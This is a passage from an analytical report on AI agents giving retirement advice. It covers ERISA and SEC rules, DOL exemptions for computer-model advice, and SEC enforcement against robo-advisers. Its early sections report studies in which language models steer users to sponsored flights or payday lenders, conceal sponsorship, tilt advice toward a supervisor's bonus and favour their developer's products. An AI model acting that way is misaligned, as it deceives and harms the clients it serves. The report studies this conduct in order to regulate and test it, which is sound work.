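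Disclosure allows arrangements that some clients want, such as commission-free trading funded by payment for order flow. A ban can block deals that would have helped the client, which is why ERISA needs so many exemptions. But Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure depends on clients having the time and skill to assess it and being able to take their business elsewhere. The rollover is often the conflict of interest that earns the firm the most, yet since the return of the five-part test it often falls outside ERISA's ban.

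### Does disclosure protect people from a persuasive chatbot?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People using an ordinary search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, picked one 22.4% of the time. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

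The researchers then warned a further group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and very few participants could identify what the chatbot had promoted.

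Disclosure seems to have had more effect on political subjects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before a conversation about public policy made the chatbot less persuasive. Of those told, 79% recalled the disclosure correctly afterwards. People may defend a political opinion more firmly than a choice of book, and neither experiment involved retirement savings. Still, the ebook result suggests that a label beside a firm's own fund may not be enough when the firm's agent argues for that fund in conversation.

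### When the instructions mention a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the original study of how models handle advertising conflicts, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. The customer could choose between an unsponsored flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

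Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The models had to infer wealth from details such as the customer's occupation, whereas an agent connected to a retirement account can read the balance.

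In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Models often brought up the sponsored alternative, and in 65% of those cases on average, they did not disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a firm that checked its agent's answers only for factual errors would have found nothing wrong.

Telling the model to act only for the customer helped in many cases but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every such instruction, including the one to serve only the customer, and often did so more than 90% of the time. This resembles the finding by Bakshi and colleagues that a fiduciary instruction did not make a model's portfolios more stable.

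The last experiment came closest to financial advice. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for help, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended these lenders. The other nine models recommended them at least 60% of the time, so the condition about the customer's benefit gave little protection.

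*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the study mostly shows models following instructions, which is desirable, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. The experiment doesn't show any chatbot on the market steering its users. ChatGPT displays its ads separately, below the answer, according to an audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues. But an adviser that writes such an instruction can't defend itself by saying that the model followed it, because the instruction is the firm's own act. The instruction also left the model a choice, and the differences between models show that a firm's choice of model affects how loyal its agent is.

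### A table defeats the sponsor, with one exception

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. These rates depend on which AI model judges the replies. When two other models judged the same open-weight replies, the rates were 65% and 71%.

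The size of the commission had little effect on the rate of sponsored recommendations. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. A regulator therefore could not assume that a small commission produces only a small bias.

Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the customer's message requesting that the model list every flight in a neutral comparison table before picking the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models, regardless of which model judged the answers. With GPT-4o, the customer's request worked much better than an instruction from the booking site to serve only the customer, which reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

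Two flights on the same route differ mainly in price and schedule, so they are easier to compare than most investments. Two index funds that track the same market are about as easy to compare as flights, so an agent that had to list their fees in a table before choosing would probably pick the more expensive one less often. The table helps less if the menu leaves out the cheaper fund, or if the choice is between an annuity and a bond fund. Savers also have to know to ask for the table, unless a firm builds it into its agent.

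The exception is the payday lender, which the two OpenAI models promoted to the distressed customer in all 200 trials and the open-weight models promoted in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted mentions of lenders by keyword, which would also count warnings against them, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figure by less than 2%. They tested the table only on flights, but they argue that comparison would not protect someone who needs cash immediately, and that the remaining safeguard is to train models to refuse such promotions. A saver who is short of money and asks about withdrawing early from an IRA could be in a similar position.

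### When nobody asks for favouritism

These experiments depended on an instruction that a compliance officer could find and delete. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) tested whether models favour the person they report to without any such instruction. Eight models advised a fictional company on how much to spend on research, marketing or equipment. A document in the file showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above the target in half the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half. Cutting research or marketing would raise income enough to secure the bonus but reduce future sales.

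The researchers instructed every model to be objective and varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They ran 5,757 trials and scored the advice from 0 for full funding to 100 for a complete cut (0 to 1 in the paper).

When income fell short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended deeper cuts, by 8.1 points. The increase was 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 points for those that reported to the auditor. Some of the increase could be a sensible response to weaker income, so So and Imas subtract the auditor figure:

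effect of reporting to the chief executive = 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points

That difference is small and statistically borderline (p = 0.065). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor together gives a difference of 4.2 points, with stronger evidence (p = 0.027). Two further checks support the finding. The pattern did not appear for equipment spending, which did not affect the bonus. When the researchers gave the bonus to a different executive instead of the model's supervisor, the increase fell from 12.2 points to 4.2.

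Five of the eight models recommended significantly deeper cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not. Those three are old models, so their results don't show what a firm would get today.

So and Imas also tried to remove the bias in four of the models. Telling a model to identify any conflicts before advising reduced its response to the bonus by about 25%, with wide uncertainty. Telling it that this particular bonus was a conflict and must not influence the advice reduced the response by 81%, from 9.7 points to 1.9. A firm that can identify a specific conflict can therefore do a lot to reduce its effect on the advice.

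Ordinary business language can also shift a model's judgement. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models over 3,600 trials, using prompts that were identical except for an added instruction to maximise profitability. None of the prompts told the models to play down risks, but the added instruction made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss possible safety violations and 13.9 points less likely to recommend telling the board.

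Neither of these studies tested advice to savers. *The Point of No Return* (2026) came closer, with a simulated investment adviser that recommended one product a month to an investor and had instructions to maximise its commissions. The researchers counted a recommendation as deceptive if the product had the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility of those available. This definition is useful because no reasonable view of the client's interest could justify such a choice. But the study investigates how a model comes to commit itself to a deception, and because the model was told to maximise commissions, its behaviour reveals little about how an ordinary firm's agent would behave.

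### Can a firm disclose a conflict it cannot locate?

The SEC's interpretation defines a conflict as an interest that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. A firm that knows it earns more from one fund can therefore disclose that interest without first finding out whether it biases the model.

The difficulty is greater when the interest belongs to the developer, or when the preference has no obvious source. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents were free to choose which company's AI software to build with. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When told that the competitor's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. *Value Leakage* (2026) looked for a similar bias in career advice. The user was deciding between two employers,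 one of which had made the model, and a second model checked whether the first had mentioned this conflict of interest. The paper concludes more broadly that models' values shape their answers without the models disclosing it.

Neither study concerned investments, but models do bring brand names into financial advice. Fewer than 3% of the messages that Choukhmane and colleagues collected from savers named a fund or share by its ticker symbol, but the model's answers sometimes recommended branded products, including Vanguard's. This may simply reflect how often people recommend Vanguard online. Such a recommendation raises a question of loyalty if the developer or deployer has a financial interest in the brand. Otherwise, the question is one of care, meaning whether the product suits the client.

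A deployer can ask the developer about such interests and require an answer in the contract. If the developer won't answer, the deployer cannot give its clients the facts they need for informed consent. A general warning that the model may have hidden biases would not be enough, because a client can't judge a conflict without knowing whom it favours or how much it might cost. Under the SEC's reasoning, the deployer should then eliminate or reduce the conflict, for example by using ordinary code instead of the model to choose the fund.

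The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if companies cannot ensure their agents' good faith because the models are too opaque, that is a reason not to deploy the agents rather than a reason not to regulate them. The argument is persuasive for an agent that chooses freely among products that pay the firm different amounts. It is less persuasive for an agent that can buy only three outside index funds, none of which pays the firm, because a hidden preference among the three could do little harm.

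If a fiduciary's agent uses its discretion to put plan money into a fund that pays the fiduciary more, the payment and the choice are enough to raise a problem under section 406 of ERISA. The worker does not have to show that the payment influenced the model. A 2023 SEC proposal, since withdrawn, would have required advisers and brokers to address some technology-related conflicts directly instead of relying on disclosure.

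### Could software be more loyal than a human adviser?

Software earns no commission and has no sales target. A firm cannot easily stop its human advisers from knowing which products are profitable, but it can keep that information from an agent. In the experiment by So and Imas, the models had information about the bonus only because the researchers had put it in the file. When the bonus was at risk, 41% of the explanations mentioned it, even among models that reported to the auditor. A firm can keep its incentives from reaching the agent this way, at almost no cost, by leaving its revenue figures out of the agent's instructions and documents.

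There is also evidence that models can resist pressure from clients. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested seven models on twelve investment opportunities, some legitimate and some fraudulent, and compared 3,360 AI conversations with the responses of 1,201 people. The models were better than the people at detecting fraud and at resisting investors who wanted to hear that a scheme was sound. Unlike the flight and bonus experiments, this study tested financial advice, but the pressure came from the investor rather than the firm's revenue, so an agent could pass the test and still favour the firm's funds.

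A firm can test for that directly by running the same cases with and without the incentive. A similar check, suggested by So and Imas, keeps the task fixed and changes only whether the interests of the person the model reports to align with good advice. A firm could give its agent 1,000 invented clients twice, first with its usual instructions and documents and then with every reference to revenue or partners removed. This would not work with a human adviser, who would still remember the incentive in the second run. If the agent put 46% of the money in the firm's own funds the first time and 31% the second, the references would account for the difference of 15 percentage points.

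The test would miss a conflict of interest that comes from the fund menu or the agent's training. If every fund on the menu belongs to the firm, the agent will put 100% in the firm's funds both times, and the measured difference will be zero. A preference learned in training is also present in both runs, so the difference won't reveal it. To detect either conflict, the firm would have to add cheaper outside equivalents to the menu and count how often the agent still chose the more expensive fund.

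## ERISA's existing rules for advice from a computer model

A company that runs a 401(k) plan often manages some of the funds on the plan's menu. Section 406 of ERISA prohibits the company from giving workers advice that increases its own fees, whether through a person or an AI agent, unless an exemption applies. Congress added an exemption for conflicted advice in the Pension Protection Act of 2006 so that more firms could advise workers who choose their own investments. One version of the exemption expressly covers advice from a computer model.

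The exemption is in sections 408(b)(14) and 408(g) of ERISA (29 U.S.C. § 1108). The Department of Labor's *Investment Advice* (2011) contains the detailed regulation, 2550.408g-1, and explains each condition. The tax code has a matching exemption for IRAs.

### Level fees or a certified model

The exemption covers advice about the investments available under the plan, the trades that follow from that advice, and the fees the adviser and its affiliates earn as a result. The adviser must be a registered investment adviser, bank, insurer or broker, or one of their affiliates or representatives.

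A firm can qualify by levelling its fees, so that nothing the adviser receives varies with the investments the worker selects. DOL applies this to bonuses, promotions, gifts and trips as well as commissions. The limit covers an affiliate only if the affiliate also gives advice. A fund company could therefore set up an advisory subsidiary that charges $60 a year whatever the worker buys, while a sister company earns more when the worker buys the group's own funds. The sister company may not reward the adviser for steering workers towards those funds.

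The fee test is the easier way for an AI agent to qualify, because nobody has to certify the model. However, a language model can favour the group's funds because of its instructions or training while the subsidiary's fee stays flat. The fee test would not detect this, though ERISA's duty of loyalty would still forbid it. The test was a sensible way to control human advisers because they respond to pay.

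If the adviser's pay varies with the worker's choices, the firm needs a certified computer model. A firm with no such conflict anywhere in its group generally needs no exemption for its advice.

### What the model has to do

The model must use investment theories that are generally accepted and that consider how much each asset class has returned in the past and how risky it has been. When DOL asked which theories qualify, commenters agreed only on modern portfolio theory, which compares mixes of assets by expected return and overall risk. DOL left "generally accepted investment theories" undefined so that advisers could keep up with research, but the adviser must prove that its model complies. A language model can explain portfolio theory without calculating anything, so its explanation is weak evidence that it applied the theory.

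The model must also account for fees and give appropriate weight to the factors it uses to estimate future returns. DOL warned that a fund's past performance is not an adequate predictor on its own. An agent that picked a stock fund solely because it had the best five-year record would not meet this requirement.

The regulation requires the model to request the worker's age, time horizon, risk tolerance, current investments, other assets or income, and investment preferences, and to use whatever the worker supplies. Industry commenters asked DOL to drop the mandatory questions, but it refused. Ordinary code can make an agent ask every question, but getting a language model to use the answers is harder. An expert who saw results like those of Choukhmane and colleagues or Ross and Lo would have good reason not to certify the model.

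The statute requires the model to use "prescribed objective criteria" to build portfolios from the plan's funds. The regulation replaces "prescribed" with "appropriate". A scoring rule that the firm fixes in advance satisfies either wording. An agent that works out new criteria in each conversation fits the statute's wording poorly, and its operator would have to argue that the agent's behavior is consistent enough to count as criteria.

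The model may not inappropriately favour funds that the adviser or its affiliates offer, or funds that earn them more. The firm must design and operate the model to avoid such recommendations, so keeping revenue figures out of its instructions is not enough. If training had led the model to favour a famous brand that belonged to the adviser, the firm would have to correct for that.

Finally, the model must consider every investment option that the plan designates, with two exceptions. DOL had proposed to let models leave out employer stock and target-date funds, but decided that software could handle both. It was less sure about annuities, so a model may omit them if the worker receives a general description of how they work. The model may also leave out funds that the worker has asked it to exclude.

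### What an expert could certify

Before the firm uses the model, an independent expert must certify in writing that it meets these requirements. The expert cannot have developed the model or have a material affiliation with the adviser. DOL does not require particular credentials, but the adviser must choose the expert prudently.

An expert reviewing a fixed formula can read the code and check the calculations. A language model's internal workings are much harder to interpret, but the expert can examine its instructions, the fund data, the code that checks its output, and its recommendations for thousands of invented workers. The certificate must describe the expert's methods, how they demonstrated compliance, and any limits imposed on them. If the developer let the expert query the model but not examine its training, the expert would probably have to disclose that.

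The exemption doesn't require a model to give identical answers to identical questions. A model that recommends 60% in stocks on Monday and 62% on Tuesday could comply if both portfolios meet the exemption's requirements. But the expert must certify that the model meets those requirements, and the regulation doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. If the expert tests 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no violation, the expert can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which would still allow up to 100 noncompliant recommendations in 100,000 consultations.

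A firm could avoid much of this by having the expert certify a conventional calculator and using the language model only to collect facts and explain the result. But if the language model turns "I want growth but I'd hate to lose money" into a risk score of 6 out of 10, that score affects the portfolio, so the expert should test that step too.

The chatbot's explanation can also break the rule that the certified model must be the only source of advice in the programme. If the calculator recommends 30% in foreign stocks, the worker says that seems high, and the chatbot suggests 20%, the worker has received advice from uncertified software. Workers may request other advice, but only if nobody connected with the programme has solicited the request. A chatbot that ends its answers by offering to look at alternatives would make that exception difficult to use.

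### When an update needs a new certificate

The statute requires a new certificate after "material modifications". Under the regulation, a modification is material if it *may* affect whether the model meets the requirements, and the firm must obtain the new certificate before using the modified version. DOL has not applied this test to language models, but the likely results are as follows.

| Change | New certificate? |
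|---|---|
| Developer retrains or replaces the language model that chooses the portfolio | Yes |
| Deployer rewrites the instructions for choosing funds | Yes |
| Developer updates a language model that only explains a certified calculator's result | Probably not, if code prevents it from changing the result or adding advice |
| Plan adds a fund to its menu | Probably not for a formula certified to handle changing menus; unclear for a language model, which may react to the fund's name |
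| A fund's fee changes in the data | No, if the expert certified the model to read current fees |

A deployer that does not control the developer's updates would need a contract that keeps the model's current version in place until an expert has certified the next one.

The exemption does not protect transactions that fail its conditions. If the failures form a pattern or practice, the adviser loses protection for all its advice transactions during the period of those failures, which exposes it to the excise tax. A policy of automatically accepting every update would look like a practice, though a single unnoticed update might be treated as an accident.

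Frequent certification could also threaten the expert's independence. If more than 10% of the expert's annual gross revenue comes from the adviser, the regulation treats the relationship as material and disqualifies the expert. A small specialist firm that certified one client's agent every month might exceed that limit.

### Approval, audits and disclosure

The remaining conditions also apply to level-fee arrangements. A plan fiduciary with no stake in the advice or the funds, usually the employer, must approve the arrangement. This fiduciary must prudently choose and periodically review the adviser, but has no duty to monitor the advice that each worker receives. For an IRA, the owner approves the arrangement.

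Every year an independent auditor must check whether the arrangement and the advice comply. The auditor may examine a sample but should enlarge it if a pattern of failures appears. Checking that the firm followed its own policies is not enough, so the auditor of an AI agent must read actual conversations and compare the recommendations with the workers' data. The person who certified the model cannot also be the auditor. The employer receives the report, while an IRA provider may post it online. If an IRA audit finds any violation, the adviser must send the report to DOL.

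The adviser must keep, for at least six years, the records needed to determine compliance. Developers often withdraw models sooner than that, so the adviser may be unable to rerun an old decision. It should therefore save the full inputs and outputs when each decision is made.

Before giving any advice, the adviser must disclose in writing:

- its fees and its financial ties to the recommended investments
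- the part its affiliates played in developing the programme and selecting the menu
- the funds' past performance
- how it will use the worker's information
- that it is acting as a fiduciary
- that the worker may hire another adviser with no such ties

An average participant must be able to understand the notice. An agent can easily deliver it, but the firm should use fixed text because a model that paraphrases the notice may omit the least flattering sentence. The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that such a notice may have little effect once a persuasive conversation begins. The certification and audit matter more here because they do not depend on the worker's vigilance.

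Congress also made anyone who develops or markets the computer model a fiduciary. A literal reading might include the company that trained the underlying language model, although that company could argue that it supplied only a component of the advice program. A companion regulation, 2550.408g-2, lets one eligible firm that develops or markets the program elect in writing to be the only one treated as a fiduciary for doing so. A deployer could use this election to settle which firm has that status before launching its agent.

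### An agent that trades by itself

Both versions of the exemption require trades to occur "solely at the direction" of the worker. An agent may recommend a sale, but it may place the order only after the worker approves it.

DOL's explanation of the 2011 regulation allows some automation. Suppose a worker approves a portfolio of 60% in a named stock fund and 40% in a named bond fund, with rebalancing whenever the mix drifts by five percentage points. The agent can then rebalance without asking again, because the worker has approved both the circumstances and the investments. Before the agent can use a different bond fund for the rebalancing, the worker must have advance notice and a reasonable time to object, generally at least 30 days. Changing the target to 50% stocks requires the worker's affirmative approval.

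A general permission to "manage my account" would therefore not be enough. DOL also declined a request to extend the regulation to managed accounts, in which the adviser has discretion over the investments. ERISA does not ban agents with discretion, but an operator that earns more from some of the agent's choices needs a legal basis other than this regulation for those choices.

### SunAmerica and the independent expert

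DOL had accepted one such arrangement five years before Congress acted. SunAmerica, a financial group that sold funds to 401(k) plans, wanted to offer workers two services: one would recommend a portfolio, and the other would invest the worker's account in one automatically. Either service could increase SunAmerica's fees by moving money into its own funds, so the company applied for an exemption.

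The Department of Labor concluded in *Advisory Opinion 2001-09A* (2001) that SunAmerica did not need an exemption from section 406 of ERISA, which forbids a fiduciary to use its authority to increase its own pay. Under SunAmerica's proposal, an independent financial expert would have sole control of the method for selecting portfolios. A computer program would apply that method to each worker's data, and SunAmerica could not alter the output. The portfolios would therefore not result from SunAmerica's use of its authority, even if they raised its income.

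The opinion depended on several safeguards. SunAmerica's payments could not exceed 5% of the expert's annual gross income, and neither those payments nor the decision to keep the expert could depend on how much the portfolios earned for SunAmerica. The programmers had no affiliation with the company. A separate plan fiduciary approved the programme after full disclosure, and rebalancing followed a mechanical formula. SunAmerica remained a fiduciary and had to select and monitor the service prudently.

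The most important difference for AI agents is that the opinion, unlike the 2006 exemption, covers automatic investment. An agent could invest a worker's savings in a portfolio without asking for approval each time, if the independent expert's method determined the portfolio.

It is less clear how much of the work a language model could do. If the provider's own model chose the funds, the provider would exercise the control that SunAmerica gave up. The expert could use a language model in the method, but might struggle to claim sole control if an outside developer could change the model at any time.

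The opinion assumes that SunAmerica has no discretion over how it communicates or carries out the recommendations, and that the expert writes the worksheet for collecting workers' data. A provider's chatbot that only talks to workers would still depart from those facts if it rephrased the questions or praised one portfolio more warmly than another. The safest design would give the expert control of the questions and explanations as well as the calculation.

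That caution matters because an advisory opinion formally protects only the parties that requested it, on the facts they described. Other firms can copy the structure, but the opinion becomes less useful to them the further they depart from it.

### Exemption 2020-02 and its exclusion of robo-advice

The broadest exemption for conflicted advice is the Department of Labor's *Prohibited Transaction Exemption 2020-02, Improving Investment Advice for Workers & Retirees* (2020). It lets advisers, brokers, banks and insurers receive commissions, revenue sharing and other payments that section 406 and the tax code would otherwise forbid, including payments that result from a rollover.

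In return, the firm must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary, give advice in the client's best interest, charge no more than reasonable compensation and avoid misleading statements. It must also disclose and mitigate its conflicts, document why any recommended rollover is in the client's interest, and review its compliance every year. It does not need an outside expert to certify a model.

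The original text excludes advice "generated solely by an interactive website" without personal interaction with an investment professional. JD Supra's *The New Fiduciary Rule (8)* explains that the exclusion means that if a fiduciary robo-adviser recommends its own products or receives revenue sharing for its recommendations, all its compensation is in practice prohibited unless another exemption applies.

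The Department of Labor's *Amendment to Prohibited Transaction Exemption 2020-02* (2024) removed the exclusion of robo-advisers. The department had seen no evidence that robo-advisers could not meet the exemption's conditions, and it thought that excluding them could reduce access to cheap advice. A few commenters complained that the change favoured software over people. The department answered that both would have to meet the same conditions.

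The amendment never took effect, because a federal court in Texas suspended and later vacated it along with the 2024 fiduciary rule. The Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), the notice that implemented the rulings, reprints the 2020 text, including the robo-advice exclusion.

An operator whose agent gives advice without a human adviser would probably not qualify for the exemption, even if a court read the exclusion narrowly. The operator might argue that an agent in a phone app is not a "website", or that it uses plan records rather than information the worker supplies. But the exemption defines an eligible firm as one that employs or retains an investment professional, and defines that professional as "an individual". A firm with no human adviser involved in its advice does not easily fit that definition.

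The word "solely" suggests that a firm could use an agent alongside a human adviser. The text does not specify how much the human must do, and a brief call to approve whatever the software proposed might not satisfy a court. The Department of Labor's original commentary is no longer reliable guidance, because the department now regards all of it as effectively vacated. A small firm that adds a human adviser could also lose its SEC registration as an internet adviser.

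A separate exclusion limits the exemption to advice, so it would not cover an agent with discretion over an account, even if a human were involved. The 2024 amendment would have kept that limit.

The 2006 exemption does not clearly cover a recommendation to roll savings over from the plan into an IRA, because it covers advice about investments available under the plan. Exemption 2020-02 covers rollovers, but not when software alone gives the advice. An operator that is already a fiduciary may therefore have no clear exemption if the agent it provides through the plan recommends the operator's own IRA. An outside company does not need an exemption if its rollover recommendation does not meet the five-part test for fiduciary advice.

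### How much firms use these exemptions

Almost every large 401(k) provider seemed to set up a programme similar to SunAmerica's in the months after the opinion, according to PLANSPONSOR's trade-press column *IMHO*.

Use of the 2006 exemption is much harder to measure because the regulation created no central register and most audit reports go to employers rather than DOL. In 2011 DOL predicted that advice under the Act would reduce investors' mistakes by $7 billion to $18 billion a year, at a cost of $2 billion to $5 billion, but these forecasts do not show how many workers or programmes use the exemption. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still lists both the exemption's regulation and its companion.

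Providers had good reasons to prefer the older structure, which already existed, allowed automatic investment, and did not require the annual audit that Congress added. Congress left it in place in 2006, and DOL confirmed the following year that firms could still rely on its earlier guidance. DOL was also slow to settle the regulation for the new exemption. It issued one in January 2009, withdrew it that November over concerns about conflicts of interest, and did not complete the replacement until 2011.

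## What regulators have punished automated advisers for

The SEC publishes its enforcement orders, while audit reports on certified computer models mostly go to employers, so the public learns little from those reports about how automated advice goes wrong. The SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers in December 2018, over false statements and misleading advertising (SEC, 2018). Most later cases have also been about differences between what a firm told its clients and what its software or staff did.

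The main charge is usually violating section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which bans practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on a client. The SEC has to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive, so a firm can violate the section if its engineers change the software and nobody updates the website. Section 206(4) and its rules forbid misleading advertisements and require registered advisers to adopt and implement written compliance policies.

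The table covers nine firms that served ordinary savers. All of them settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Firm and year | Provisions | Harm or fault | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Section 206(2); advertising, referral and compliance rules; record-keeping; untrue statement in a filing | Some tax losses postponed | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Section 206(2); advertising and compliance rules; record-keeping | Misleading performance figures | $80,000 |
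| SoFi Wealth, 2021 | Section 206(2); compliance rule | Taxes triggered by a switch to the group's own funds | $300,000 |
| Schwab, 2022 | Antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act | Lower returns from cash in most market conditions | $187 million |
| Betterment, 2023 | Section 206(2); compliance rule; record-keeping | About $4 million in lost potential tax benefits | $9 million |
| Delphia, 2024 | Section 206(2); marketing and compliance rules | False claims about AI | $225,000 |
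| Global Predictions, 2024 | Section 206(2); marketing and compliance rules | False claims about AI and other services | $175,000 |
| Vanguard Advisers, 2025 | Section 206(2); compliance rule | Contradictory statements about advisers' bonuses | $19.5 million |
| Empower, 2025 | Section 206(2) for the adviser; Regulation Best Interest for its affiliated broker | Fees paid after conflicted advice | $5.99 million |

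### Software that stopped matching its description

Regulators have punished both Wealthfront and Betterment over tax-loss harvesting. Suppose an investor paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000. The software sells the fund, recording a $2,000 loss that can reduce the investor's tax bill, and buys a similar fund so that the portfolio hardly changes. If the investor buys the original fund within 30 days of the sale, the sale becomes a "wash sale" and the loss can't reduce that year's tax.

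Wealthfront falsely told clients from October 2012 to May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). Its tax-loss harvesting program could cause a wash sale when it rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade. At least 31% of the accounts using the program had wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested between 2014 and 2016. The SEC charged the firm with fraud for misdescribing the program, even though it mostly worked.

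According to the same order, Wealthfront paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring clients, based on how much each new client deposited, without making the required disclosures. It also failed to keep some of the Twitter direct messages it sent about advice. The record-keeping rule covers written communications about recommendations, so a registered adviser would presumably have to keep its agent's conversations with clients too.

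Betterment's case is more useful to anyone running an agent because its software failed in several ways. In January 2016, constraints on trading volume led the firm to scan each account for losses every other trading day instead of daily. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) found that the firm did not analyse the effect on clients at the time or tell them about the change. The firm kept promising daily scans in some of its marketing until 2019. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, or about $76 each.

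Betterment also didn't explain that combining its portfolio with one designed by an outside manager could reduce the benefit of tax-loss harvesting. The two portfolios sometimes used the same funds, and Betterment had sensibly programmed its software not to harvest losses where the overlap might cause a wash sale. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million in total.

Two coding errors at Betterment caused the largest losses per account. They switched off tax-loss harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on, and at least 700 of those accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million, or nearly $1,600 each. Each error lasted more than two and a half years. Betterment discovered one after a client asked about it and the other after an outside advisory firm did.

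From July 2017, Betterment's policy required its compliance chief or a delegate to evaluate whether software changes required new disclosures. The wrong statements remained for almost two more years, partly because the firm lacked procedures to make sure engineers told the compliance staff who reviewed disclosures about changes to the algorithms. An AI agent could make this problem worse if its developer updates it without announcing the changes.

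In July 2018 Betterment added a contract term denying liability for missed tax-loss harvests and did not notify existing clients. The SEC treated material contract changes made without notice as a breach of fiduciary duty. Betterment's $9 million penalty, more than twice the estimated loss, went into a fund for affected clients. The median payout to those who had missed tax benefits was expected to be less than $100, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023).

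The same kind of fault could easily affect retirement savers, even though tax-loss harvesting is useless inside a 401(k) plan or an IRA, where trades trigger no tax. If a firm promises that its agent will check portfolios daily but has it check only weekly to save computing costs, the SEC could bring a similar case. A saver who also has a taxable account could lose a deduction if the agent sells a fund there at a loss and buys it back in the IRA.

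The SEC punished Hedgeable for its advertising. Hedgeable published a "Robo-Index" that compared its clients' returns for 2014 and 2015 with those of two competitors. *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) found that Hedgeable's own figures came from 22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others. Hedgeable had counted only accounts invested for a full calendar year, which probably favoured clients who were doing well. It had estimated the competitors' returns from information on their websites. It also presented 4.2% as its clients' annual return, when that was the two-year total and the annual return was 2.07%.

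Hedgeable's compliance officer did not know that social media posts counted as marketing. The firm's main error was to advertise returns based on only some of its customers. A company advertising an AI agent's returns could repeat that error by counting only the customers who kept the agent connected all year.

### Own funds, idle cash and undisclosed bonuses

On 12 April 2019, SoFi Wealth sold outside funds in about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new funds sponsored by its parent company. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds, or that it was using their money partly to promote the SoFi brand. It also had not disclosed its plan to invest heavily in the new funds on their second day of trading, which made the funds more attractive to the market.

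SoFi also failed to consider the tax consequences of the switch, which many clients incurred. This failure makes the case more relevant to the duty of care than most. Before it was penalized, SoFi credited clients' accounts to cover the capital gains taxes they might owe, according to InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019). The penalty came to $15 per account.

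The largest payment in the table came from Schwab, whose robo-adviser kept part of every portfolio in cash. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash. Its own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab profited because its affiliated bank lent out the cash at a higher rate than it paid clients. Schwab advertised the service as free of advisory fees and hidden fees.

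The $187 million consisted of about $52 million in surrendered profit and interest and a $135 million penalty. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that the cash level was really decided "by how much money the company wanted to make".

Schwab later gave clients an example, which My Money Blog reproduced, of what the bank earned on their cash. On a $100,000 account with $10,000 in cash, the bank earned 1.03% of the cash, or $103 a year, after paying the client interest. The rate is from early 2022, and the amount rises or falls with interest rates.

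The cash can cost the client much more than the bank earns. Assume that the rest of the portfolio returns 6% a year, that cash pays 0.5%, and that the software restores the one-tenth share every year:

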